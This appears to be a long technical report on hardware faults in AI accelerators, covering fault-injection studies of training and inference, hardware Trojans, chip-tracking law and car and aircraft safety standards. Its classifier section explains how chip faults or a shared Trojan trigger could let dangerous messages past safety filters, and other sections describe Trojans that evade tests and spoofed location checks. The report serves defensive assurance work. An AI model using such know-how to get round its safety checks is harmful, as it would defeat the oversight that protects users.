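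A second experiment measured performance after fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. It used Mistral-7B, an open model, fine-tuned on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On CosmosQA, a set of common-sense questions, the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%, and 14 of the 15 others scored between 89.7% and 90.8%.

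However, the models often gave different answers. The paper says that the errors changed no more answers than shuffling the training data did on a healthy machine. Its results support this on five of the six question sets, excluding two badly damaged models. On the sixth, ScienceQA, errors on six of the 15 machines changed more answers than shuffling did, up to 21.5% compared with 14.6% for shuffling. The model with the most changed answers was slightly more accurate than the healthy machine's, so the changes weren't clearly harmful.

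Both badly damaged models came from the same machine. One scored zero on CosmosQA after its loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the other scored zero on RACE, a set of reading questions. The machine's models for the other four sets were normal. On two other machines, the loss jumped earlier and the models recovered. Early errors did the most damage in LLM-PRISM, while a late one did here. Both results are plausible, since a model is easily disturbed at the start of long training and has no time to recover at the end of short training.

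A developer would notice a score of zero. It would be harder to notice that a model with the expected accuracy answers some questions differently. But evaluations after training test the model that the errors produced, so they will detect any damage to the abilities and behaviour they cover. Training errors are therefore most worrying for behaviour that nobody tests.

### Which errors do the damage

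Altenbernd and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin controlled the errors more closely by flipping chosen bits in the inputs of a GPU's matrix instructions. They restored the inputs immediately afterwards, so that only the calculation was wrong. In a 60-million-parameter model, only flips in the exponent bits measurably affected the loss.

The backward pass was much more sensitive to errors than the forward pass. Part of the reason is gradient clipping, which training software uses to prevent overly large steps. If the overall size G of the gradients is above a limit L, the software multiplies every gradient by L/G. One huge wrong value therefore shrinks all the correct gradients too. If G is infinite, L/G is zero, so the step contributes nothing and the optimizer continues in its previous direction, using its running averages. In a large job, one faulty GPU could waste the work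 of thousands of others this way.

Training without clipping was worse. A single corrupted gradient made one of the optimizer's running averages infinite, and the model stopped learning.

Rare errors did little harm here too. The loss after 1,000 steps was normally 4.30. It rose to 7.38 with errors in every step, 4.77 with errors in one step in ten and 4.33 with errors in one in 100, but stayed at 4.30 with errors in one in 1,000. In longer runs with more frequent errors, the team estimated that each injected fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

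These results differ from *LLM-PRISM*'s, in which errors in the forward pass were among the most harmful and errors in parameter gradients were mostly harmless. The experiments' designs may explain the difference. The Berlin team used one GPU, so no healthy GPUs diluted its errors. It also flipped single bits in single instructions, while *LLM-PRISM* copied error patterns that could corrupt a whole patch of a matrix at once. Neither team tested these explanations.

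| Study | Source of the errors | Largest model | Hardware in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-PRISM* | Patterns from simulated permanent faults | 355 million parameters | 16 GPUs, one of them faulty |
| *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* | Real defects in 15 machines | About 8 billion parameters | One faulty machine |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Flipped bits in matrix instructions | 1.3 billion parameters | One GPU |

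### What small models can't show

Frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, and companies train them for months on thousands of accelerators. The experiments differ from this in several important ways.

One difference is the error rate. Google's median defective accelerator gave one wrong output per 1,100 hours. If a training step takes ten seconds, that is about one error in 400,000 steps, while the lowest rate in LLM-PRISM was one in 1,000. Judging by the small models, a typical defective accelerator would have no visible effect on the finished model. But some defective chips make errors constantly, and those few probably do most of the damage. ByteDance found faulty GPUs in its production jobs by investigating loss spikes.

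Large jobs also split each copy of the model across many GPUs, so an error in one part reaches the others directly. Averaging over many copies weakens moderate errors, and would weaken them more with 1,000 copies than with 16. It does little against an extreme error, since 10^38 divided by 1,000 is still 10^35.

Longer training gives rare events more chances to occur. The Harvard and Amazon researchers saw no loss spikes when they trained a model from scratch, although real training jobs do have them. They suggest that their run was too short or their model too small. Model size might matter. In LLM-PRISM, perplexity changed in a slightly larger share of FP16 runs for the larger GPT-2 model (13.8%) than for the smaller one (11.0%), but two small models are too few to establish a trend.

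None of these studies covers the later training stages, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The closest evidence is the fine-tuning experiment, in which a late error ruined a model that had little time to recover.

### Errors while a model is answering

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

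*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, with more than 13 million faults injected into models, most with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each trial had one fault, which flipped one or two bits in a calculated value or two bits in a stored parameter. The experiment excluded single flips in memory because error-correcting codes repair them.

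When every trial contained an error, performance fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% in the worst case. Errors would be much rarer in a real service, so its average loss would be far smaller. The generated text was often clearly worse even when accuracy had barely changed. Performance fell more on tasks that require a long answer than on multiple-choice questions. Asking the model to reason step by step helped, because it could sometimes recover from a wrong token.

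*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, one flipped bit per trial lowered accuracy by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on mathematics and programming. For multiple-choice questions, calculation errors did the most harm when they occurred as the model computed its first token, because that token is the answer. Errors in the last three or four layers were also more harmful than errors in earlier layers, because few calculations remained to dampen them.

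Flipping most bits had little effect, but flipping the highest exponent bit in FP16 cut one model's accuracy on a set of yes/no questions from 84% to 63%. BF16 was the most fragile format because its larger exponent allows larger errors. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 produces 1.7 × 10^38 in BF16, compared with 32,768 in FP16.

If the server computes the first token twice and compares the results, it catches 82% of the errors that would have lowered accuracy, according to Huang and colleagues, and the first token takes only 3.4% longer. The check misses errors that corrupt the stored context, because both calculations then start from the same wrong data.

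Researchers have begun to study inference in other ways. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injects faults into individual GPU instructions and compares models by architecture, size and task difficulty. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) mainly studies attackers who deliberately flip bits in memory, but it reports that even random flips, at a very high rate, ruined a small model in 26 of 500 trials.

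The two large inference studies model a brief disturbance, such as a particle strike, that affects one answer. But a defective GPU could remain in a server for weeks and repeat its error for many users. None of the studies cited here measured how such a GPU changes a model's answers.

### A software fault that looked like bad hardware

Three separate faults, none of them a defective chip, caused the best-documented case of corrupted answers in a commercial service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, explains how they made its model Claude give worse answers for several weeks. The company serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

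The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

The second was a wrong setting on TPU servers, which made the model occasionally choose very unlikely tokens. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Random hardware errors can have similar effects. Huang and colleagues found that injected faults sometimes made a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese.

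The third was a bug in the compiler that translates programs for TPUs. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token in BF16, but the compiler ran some of the operations in 32-bit arithmetic to save time. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the list of candidates. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug that sometimes made a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

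The symptoms closely resembled those of a defective chip. They changed with the operations that ran before or after the search, and with whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Code that reproduced the bug on TPUs gave correct results on CPUs, which helped show that the intended calculation was not at fault. Comparing two TPUs might not have helped, because the same compiler had prepared the program for both.

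Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to find the causes. Its evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, dates the start of the investigation to late August, after complaints had increased, and the close of the incident to 17 September. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

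If a fault that affected up to 16% of a model's requests was this hard to recognise, a single defective chip among thousands would be even harder to find from users' complaints. When answers get worse, engineers can't tell from the answers alone whether software or hardware is the cause.

### Refusals, safety classifiers and evaluation scores

None of the studies cited here measured whether random hardware errors make a model more likely to comply with dangerous requests, change the decisions of a safety classifier, or alter the results of safety evaluations. The nearest evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common false beliefs. Huang and colleagues found that errors while the model generated the first token lowered the average score from 62.8% to 60.4%. Sun and colleagues found that errors in calculations sometimes raised the score considerably, but neither result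 is much evidence about refusals.

We can roughly bound how much defective GPUs change evaluation scores. If one GPU in 1,000 is defective, each copy of the model runs on eight GPUs, and the evaluation is spread evenly over a large fleet, about 0.8% of the answers come from a copy with a defective GPU. Most of those answers will still be correct, so the average score would barely change. The risk is greater if the whole evaluation runs on a few machines and one is defective, or if the result depends on a handful of long tasks rather than thousands of short questions.

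A safety classifier may be more vulnerable to an undetected error, because one calculation decides whether a message gets through. If the classifier is a language model that answers with a single token, such as "safe" or "unsafe", it resembles the multiple-choice tests in which the first token was the weak point. An error could make the classifier block a harmless message or pass a dangerous one, and the first mistake does less harm.

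These tests would not be expensive. Huang and colleagues have published their fault-injection software, and their study took about 3,000 GPU-hours. A similar study could replace the school questions with dangerous requests and count how often a fault changes whether the model refuses.

Many classifiers return a score, and the program blocks a message if the score is above a threshold. A faulty chip that always returned zero would let every message through. So would one that always returned NaN ("not a number"), because the comparison would be false. Developers can fix the NaN problem by having the program release a message only if its score is below the threshold. A score of zero would still pass, and catching it would take a second score from another chip.

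## Testing for deliberately altered chips

A hardware Trojan is a circuit that someone has deliberately added to a chip or altered. It usually has a trigger, which activates under a chosen condition, and a payload, which then corrupts a result, leaks data or shuts the chip down. Unlike an accidental defect, a Trojan can be designed to evade testing, because the people who alter the circuit can find out which tests the chip will face and make sure that none of them activates the trigger.

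Factory tests are weak at detecting deliberate alterations. If the alteration is in the design files, the altered chip passes its scan tests, just as a chip with a design error does. If the foundry adds it later, no test pattern targets the extra gates, because the patterns are generated from design files that don't contain them.

Built-in self-test has a similar problem. A faulty chip occasionally produces the right signature by accident, and *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) deals with alterations that exploit this. An attacker who knows the test patterns can look for an alteration that leaves the signature unchanged. If the chip's owner chose the patterns after manufacture, the factory couldn't prepare for them.

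### A circuit that reacts to one value

Suppose an altered circuit works correctly unless one particular 64-bit value passes through it. There are 2^64 possible values, about 1.8 × 10^19. After 10^18 tests with random values, the chance that one of them was the trigger is 1 − e^(−10^18/2^64), or about 5%. Those tests would take 12 days at a trillion tests a second and 32 years at a billion.

Random testing needs about three times as many tests as there are possible values to have a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, which takes 21 months at the faster speed. A 128-bit trigger has 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all at 10^18 tests a second would take 11 trillion years.

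In random testing, the 64-bit trigger is about 180 billion times rarer than the rarest fault in ByteDance's GPU study. An accidental fault that rare could be ignored because it would almost never affect real work either, but with a Trojan, somebody knows the trigger value and can supply it on the first attempt.

Testers who have the chip's design can choose better test inputs than random values. *COVERT* (2026), a proposal for testing commercial processors, describes an earlier method called MERO, which generates inputs that activate the wires least likely to switch in normal operation. This helps against a trigger that depends on a few unusual signals, but it helps less as the trigger combines more signals.

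### What inspection can find

In the most direct method, a laboratory polishes or etches away the chip one layer at a time, photographs each layer with an electron microscope, and compares the images with the layout files or with a trusted "golden" chip. According to the 2015 paper on self-test, high-quality images of the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Some alterations change the electrical properties of the silicon without changing any visible shape, and the paper describes them as extremely difficult to find in large modern designs.

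The best public test of this method is a 2023 case study cited in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). One team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, from manufacturing generations between 90 and 28 nanometres, and another team looked for them by comparing microscope images with the original layouts. The second team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also flagged about 500 of 1.5 million unaltered standard cells. At that rate, a chip with ten billion cells would produce more than three million false alarms. Current AI accelerators also have much smaller features than any of the four chips. Better image analysis could reduce the number of false alarms. *EVHA* (2022) proposes a computer-vision system that looks for added, missing or changed cells in microscope images.

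The laboratory also destroys the chip it examines, so the result applies directly only to that copy. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry may alter only part of a batch, so a few clean samples don't show that the rest are unaltered. If one chip in 1,000 is altered, a buyer would have to destroy about 3,000 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. That is hardly practical for AI accelerators, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

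Electrical measurements leave the chip intact. An added circuit draws some current and may slow a signal slightly, so engineers compare each chip's power use and timing with those of a trusted chip. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) recommends imaging for small numbers of suspect chips and electrical methods for screening many. The main difficulty is that readings also vary between healthy chips of the same design and with temperature and voltage, as *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) explains. An added circuit's effect can be tiny by comparison. For example, a circuit of 1,000 gates has about 4,000 transistors, roughly one 84-millionth of the number in NVIDIA's Rubin GPU.

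Some electrical methods need no trusted chip for comparison. They group chips by their power measurements and treat the outliers as suspect. This works only if a minority of the chips are altered, because a batch in which every chip is altered has no outliers. Destroying a few samples to inspect them can catch an alteration present in every chip but is likely to miss one present in only a few, so a buyer who uses both methods leaves an attacker fewer options.

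#### Proofs and paperwork

Proofs about the design cover every possible input, including the trigger value that a tester would never find. Engineers can also prove that a secret, such as an encryption key, never influences an output it shouldn't affect. But a proof misses any Trojan that violates none of the stated properties, and any change the foundry makes afterwards.

According to *COVERT*, existing detection methods need a trusted reference, access to the design, or the freedom to change the design to make it easier to check. Buyers of commercial processors normally have none of these. Google is better placed with its own TPUs, though it still depends on an outside factory.

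Companies therefore also try to control the supply chain. They limit who can change the design files, record who handled each chip, and check that the chip delivered is the one that left the factory. These records make tampering harder and may help identify who did it. But they contain no information about the circuits, and they are reliable only if the people who keep them are honest.

### The dispute over the H20

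On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The regulator asked NVIDIA for explanations and "relevant proof materials" (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025).

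NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day, telling the Associated Press (via CTV News) that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA also argued that such functions should not exist, because hackers would find and use them. It gave the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip.

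The regulator could prove its claim with one demonstration, by shutting down an H20 remotely through a function that NVIDIA had not disclosed. No number of H20s that keep running would prove that such a function doesn't exist, because a chip that had one would also keep running until someone sent the right command.

NVIDIA could offer the regulator the H20's design files. The regulator would then have to understand a design with tens of billions of transistors and confirm that the files were complete and that the factory had followed them. It would also have to examine the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip's own control processors. If the firmware accepts commands from outside, a remote shutdown function doesn't need a special circuit, and NVIDIA could add the function later in an update. Even a thorough inspection would therefore cover only one version of the chip and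 its firmware. None of this is evidence that the H20 has a backdoor. The regulator's statement relied on what unnamed experts had said and on proposals that Congress had not adopted.

### Proposals for built-in security functions

Those proposals have since moved closer to becoming law. Lawmakers introduced the main one, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, and that the bill would require businesses to track their chips. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the bill takes language from the Chip Security Act. The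 House could vote on the bill within days, but it was not yet law.

Representative Bill Huizenga offered one version of such a law in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require exporters to use a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Regular audits at the customer's site would count, as would a trusted company's statements that it still has all its chips. The amendment also states that it does not direct the government to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to the hardware for location checks.

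Another permitted mechanism checks a chip's location by "ping". A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip appear farther away than it is, but never nearer. The server also has to know that the right chip replied, so the chip typically signs its answer with a secret key. If somebody extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place. The June text therefore calls for a government study of how easily people could tamper with proposed additional mechanisms, and whether these would create new vulnerabilities.

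The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA staff had privately assured him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). NVIDIA did not comment, and Foster has nothing in writing. He also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, which is much closer to remote shutdown.

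On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for US export audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The requirement is consistent with NVIDIA's 2025 denial, which concerned hidden access and remote control, but a customer who wants to exclude location tracking has to examine the software and the contract as well as the chip.

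Under a legal requirement, foreign buyers would also need to verify that the declared function does nothing else, which is just as hard to prove as the absence of a hidden function.

### Claims that depend on ruling out tampering

An operator can make claims about accidental errors without ruling out altered chips. It can measure how often its accelerators give wrong results and use that rate to predict how much computing time it will lose or how far an average evaluation score might shift. A few altered chips with inactive triggers would not make the rate wrong, but the operator can't present it as a limit on what an attacker could do.

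An operator can also support a claim about a particular result by checking that result on other hardware. Freivalds' random check for matrix products works even against deliberate errors, provided that the operator draws the random numbers after the chip has delivered its result, so that the altered circuit can't take them into account. An ordinary checksum offers less protection because an attacker can choose errors that cancel out. The random check can still miss small deliberate errors within the rounding tolerance. For other operations, the operator can repeat the calculation on a different make of chip, which is unlikely to contain the same alteration.

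Checking a chip's results cannot show that it keeps data secret, because a chip can calculate every answer correctly and still leak a model's parameters or a user's messages. Checking results also cannot show that nobody can switch the hardware off, which matters if the model controls a power station or a hospital system.

Worst-case claims also depend on ruling out tampering. Suppose a company says that no message can get past its safety classifier because of a hardware error. To guard against accidental errors, it might run the classifier on two GPUs of the same model and block the message if either run flags it, since two unrelated defects would rarely corrupt the same decision. But if both GPUs contain the same Trojan, one message containing its trigger could get past both.

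Safety evaluations have the same weakness. A Trojan that stays inactive during evaluation and activates after release would not affect the scores, and more evaluations would help only if one happened to include the trigger.

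## Judging whether the hardware is good enough for a given use

A developer who wants to rely on a cluster needs to know how many of its accelerators are likely to be defective, how often those will give wrong results, and how much error the intended use can tolerate. The published rates allow rough answers to the first two questions.

### Defective chips in a cluster

A training job the size of Llama 3's would run 16,000 GPUs for 54 days. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 chips per million produce silent errors, so this cluster would contain about 16 of them on average. If an average of m defective chips remain after screening, and defects occur independently, the chance that none remains is e^(−m).

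| Share that screening finds | Defective chips left, on average | Chance that none is left | Wrong outputs in 54 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 1 in 9 million | 19 |
| 30% | 11 | 1 in 73,000 | 13 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 20% | 2 |
| 99.7% | 0.05 | 95% | 0.06 |

NVIDIA's diagnostic tools found 30% of ByteDance's 40 defective GPUs, and Alibaba reported finding 90% of its faulty CPUs before production. For a cluster to have a 95% chance of containing no defective chips, at most about 3 chips per million could be defective, roughly 1/300 of the rate Google observed.

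The last column assumes that every defective chip makes errors at the median rate Google measured on its defective accelerators, about one wrong output per 1,100 hours, or 1.2 per chip in 54 days. Some chips make errors far more often, so the true total for an unscreened cluster is probably higher. Screening finds those error-prone chips first, so the defective chips it misses probably make fewer errors than the table shows. The number of defective chips is also uncertain. Based on Google's rates for different server platforms, this cluster would have between 5 and 30, some of which would not yet have begun to fail. Still, the estimate is in the right range. Meta attributed six interruptions of the real job to silent corruption, and many errors don't cause an interruption.

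A small system is much less likely to contain a defective chip. At 1,000 defective chips per million, a server with eight GPUs has about a 0.8% chance of containing at least one, a group of 51 chips has a 5% chance, and a group of about 700 has an even chance. Large training runs almost certainly include defective chips.

### How the car industry sets limits

Whether two or 19 wrong outputs are acceptable depends on the use, and some industries set numerical targets. The international standard ISO 26262 assigns each safety function in a road vehicle an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding, which covers functions such as airbags and antilock brakes. *Diverse Redundancy & Testability* (Saxena, 2021), a set of NVIDIA slides, lists the hardware targets for levels B to D.

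| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Latent fault metric | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Dangerous failures per billion hours | 100 | 100 | 10 |

A single-point fault can cause danger by itself. The first metric is the share of faults, weighted by how often they occur, that are harmless or that some protection catches. A latent fault does no harm alone but disables a protection unnoticed, like a broken smoke alarm. The second metric is the share of the remaining faults that do not stay hidden. One FIT, short for "failures in time", is one failure per billion hours. Saxena points out that 10 FIT is about one-fiftieth of the rate of fatal crashes on US roads.

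*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016) explains the calculation with an electric power-steering system. The circuit that drives the motor has an estimated failure rate of 28 FIT, and a failure could turn the wheel without driver input. A current check detects about 90% of such failures and cuts the power, which leaves 2.8 FIT undetected. The other 25.2 FIT are dangerous only if the check has already failed, so the car also tests the power-cutting relay each time it starts.

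The same article assumes that a car's electronics run for about 9,500 hours. Over that time, a limit of 10 FIT allows about 95 dangerous failures per million cars. Suppose that one car chip in a thousand had a silent defect, as Google estimates for its fleet, and that every such defect eventually caused a dangerous failure unless another part of the car caught it. Cars would then meet the limit only if their other parts caught at least 90% of these defects. A data-centre GPU running continuously reaches 9,500 hours in 13 months, and ByteDance found 40% of its defective GPUs around a year after deployment. If such faults depend on hours of use, many would appear in a car only towards the end of its life.

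Testing a few chips cannot confirm a failure rate of 10 FIT, because by the 3/n rule it would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on a single chip. Engineers instead calculate the rate from historical data on components. An article in In Compliance Magazine notes that these data vary widely, that analysts tend to treat related failures as independent, and that the method cannot model design or software errors. It describes the result as "a structured record of the analyst's best understanding", not a proof.

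The method also fits test escapes poorly. Component data describe parts that break at random during use, but many test escapes are defective from the first day. Saxena's overview of the standard lists manufacturing test quality with design quality, separately from random hardware faults. A chip could therefore have a calculated failure rate below 10 FIT even if nobody knows how many defective copies the factory ships.

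For an AI chip, these limits imply a very low error rate per calculation. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) calculates this rate for a small accelerator that runs a neural network in 0.3 milliseconds. To meet ASIL D, the accelerator may return a silently wrong result at most once in 4 to 10 quadrillion runs, depending on its size.

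### AI chips in cars

Car makers reach such rates mainly by adding protection around the chip. The first task is to separate brief disturbances from permanent faults. According to Saxena, NVIDIA exposed its GPUs to neutron beams equivalent to 2,000 years of natural radiation and saw no silent corruption when error-correcting codes were on in both the main memory and the on-chip memory. Brief disturbances are about a hundred times as common as permanent faults, but the codes miss some of the permanent ones.

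The car therefore has to test the chip itself. NVIDIA's *IST* describes a self-test that runs when the driver switches the car on. A separate small processor starts the test, which takes control of the whole chip, checks its logic and memory, and stores the results. The test aims for more than 90% coverage, the ASIL B target. Documentation from Infineon, another maker of car chips, describes a start-up test that checks only the storage cells relevant to safety, about 8% to 10% of the total. A fuller test runs when the driver switches the car off.

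Both Infineon tests look for stuck-at faults, so, as with factory tests, their coverage may differ greatly from the share of real defects they find.

For the highest level, ASIL D, designers usually add redundancy. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) reports that lockstep remains the dominant method. Large AI chips rarely have lockstep throughout. According to Self Drive News' *NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion Achieves Key Safety Milestones for Autonomous Vehicles*, NVIDIA's Orin chip meets ASIL D for systematic faults, such as design errors, but only ASIL B for random ones. The complete board and platform meet ASIL D. NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* names TÜV SÜD, an independent testing company, as the assessor.

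Saxena's slides show how a system can be safer than the chip inside it. In their example, a computer that fails at 200 FIT has a backup that takes over when the main computer reports a fault. If the main computer detects 99% of its own faults, the pair fails at about 2 FIT on a ten-hour drive. If it detects 90%, the pair fails at about 20 FIT, which is too high for ASIL D. Undetected faults cause nearly all of these failures because they don't trigger the backup. The slides therefore also describe a system in which two computers do the same work and a separate checker compares their results. Its failure rate hardly depends on how well each computer detects its own faults, but it does depend on the two not making the same mistake, so Saxena recommends computers of different designs.

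### Off-the-shelf chips in aircraft

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) puts the tolerated failure rate for the most critical aircraft functions at about one per billion hours, a tenth of the ASIL D limit. Aircraft makers nevertheless buy complex commercial chips. The US Federal Aviation Administration covers these chips in an advisory circular, *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), which describes an acceptable way, but not the only one, to meet its rules.

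The circular calls a custom chip "simple" only if tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly under all foreseeable conditions. It classes a commercial chip as complex if, for example, it contains graphics processing. For complex chips, the FAA says it is "impractical to completely verify all possible configurations" and difficult to identify all potential failures. The aircraft equipment maker also usually can't see the chip's design.

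The FAA responds by asking for other evidence. The equipment maker has to do the following:

- show that it has a controlled process for choosing the chip, which considers how mature the chip is and tracks the changes its manufacturer makes
- go through the manufacturer's list of known errors and check that a workaround exists for each one that matters
- define which functions the equipment uses, verify those, and show that the unused ones cannot interfere
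- identify how the chip can fail, including ways in which several copies could fail together, and pass this to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft system

For the most critical functions, the maker must also plan for an accidental change to the chip's important settings.

The safety argument is therefore about the system rather than the chip. Engineers have to work out what the aircraft does if the chip gives a wrong answer, and what it does if two copies give the same wrong answer. The circular is a limited model for AI hardware because it mainly covers design errors and incorrect use and leaves radiation effects to other guidance. It would also be of little help to a company with no second system to fall back on.

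### How data-centre accelerators compare

Data-centre chips have no comparable target. The industry sets its factory-testing goal in terms of defective chips rather than dangerous results per hour, and no check like lockstep covers the chips' arithmetic. Mitra and colleagues consider the redundancy of safety-critical systems too expensive to use widely in data centres.

Self-driving cars also need to respond to hardware faults much faster than AI training systems do. Saxena's slides set a limit of 100 milliseconds between a fault and the car's response, during which the car travels 11 feet at 75 miles per hour. Zheng and colleagues remove a faulty group of GPUs and restart training within an hour, which is fast for a training job.

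*Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) proposes using powerful chips without redesigning them by having a small, well-protected processor, called a safety island, supervise them. If the safety island detects a problem, it brings the system into a safe state, in which the system may stop working but can't cause harm. This is practical only if the safety island can recognise a dangerous output and a safe state exists. Stopping in place can be a safe state for a warehouse robot but not for an aircraft in flight.

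### The argument that nothing can be assured

The evidence on defects suggests a pessimistic argument:

1. Nobody can test an accelerator completely.
2. Some defective chips therefore pass every test.
3. Accelerators have this problem just as CPUs do.
4. Nobody can therefore certify that a particular accelerator is sound.
5. Nobody can therefore assure a use in which errors matter.

A whole chip cannot be tested completely, and the FAA says much the same about complex commercial devices. Fleet data from Google, Meta and Alibaba show that defective chips get through testing. Incomplete testing alone would not prove this, because it would miss nothing if the factory made no defects.

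There is also good evidence for extending this to accelerators. Mitra and colleagues report that their estimate holds for every type of computing chip, and ByteDance has examined defective GPUs one by one. There is less evidence about TPUs, because Google has published an error rate for defective accelerators but no separate count for TPUs.

Nobody can certify that a single chip is free of defects, but many uses need only a weaker certificate that gives a level of confidence or a limit on the error rate. If one chip in a thousand is defective, a buyer can be 99.9% confident in any given chip before testing it, and slightly more confident after it passes. The buyer can also use the 3/n rule to put a limit on the error rate for a particular workload.

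The last step doesn't follow. It assumes that a system is only as reliable as its worst chip, whereas engineers design cars and aircraft on the assumption that any part may fail. The conclusion is right only if a single wrong result is enough to cause the harm, no independent check can catch it in time, or the same flaw affects every chip that could catch it. These conditions do occur in AI systems.

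### Four replies and where they fail

**Regular circuits are easier to test.** A TPU's matrix unit repeats one small circuit 65,536 times. At a billion pairs per second, each copy could multiply every possible pair of BF16 numbers in about four seconds, and all the copies could do so at once. Mitra and colleagues list thorough tests of such grids as a promising research topic. But this BF16 test would cover only one order of inputs at one temperature and voltage, and many defects appear only under other conditions. It would also miss defects in the rest of the chip and those that affect only other number formats. ByteDance's four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication gave correct results in BF16.

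Training usually recovers from a rare wrong number, and most faults in a running model leave its answer unchanged. This is good evidence about average behavior but much weaker evidence about a single decision that depends on one token, and it does not cover defects that constantly cause large errors. Researchers have also measured this tolerance mostly on small models and ordinary tasks, so nobody knows whether a model's refusals are as robust as its general knowledge.

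**Operators can check the results.** Together, checksums and repetition on a second chip can cover almost every calculation, though rounding, the extra computation and shared design errors limit these checks. Mitra and colleagues also warn that published figures for how well application-level checks work are often inaccurate, so a developer should measure the detection rate on defective chips from its own fleet.

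Evaluations test the finished model, so a developer needs to show only that the model behaves acceptably, not that training was free of errors. This argument is only as strong as the evaluations, and it assumes that they ran on chips that worked correctly and that users receive the same parameters the developer tested.

### Training and evaluating a model

A training run on thousands of accelerators will almost certainly contain some hardware errors, so the developer should not claim that the run was error-free, but it can claim that the released parameters passed its tests. Two inexpensive measures support the claim about the parameters.

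A developer can make two checks. The first is to compare a hash of the parameters, computed when the evaluation begins, with a hash of the parameters on the serving machines. A match shows that the files are the same. The second is to repeat the most important evaluations on different machines. The chance that two unrelated eight-GPU servers both contain a defective chip is about 0.006%, so if both give the same result, a hardware error is a very unlikely explanation. With fully deterministic software, the answers should match exactly. Otherwise, the developer can compare scores and look closely at the tasks where the outcomes differ.

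This is most useful for evaluations that depend on a few long tasks, such as whether a model can carry out a complete cyberattack. One corrupted calculation could make the attempt fail and make the model appear less capable than it is.

### Filtering dangerous content

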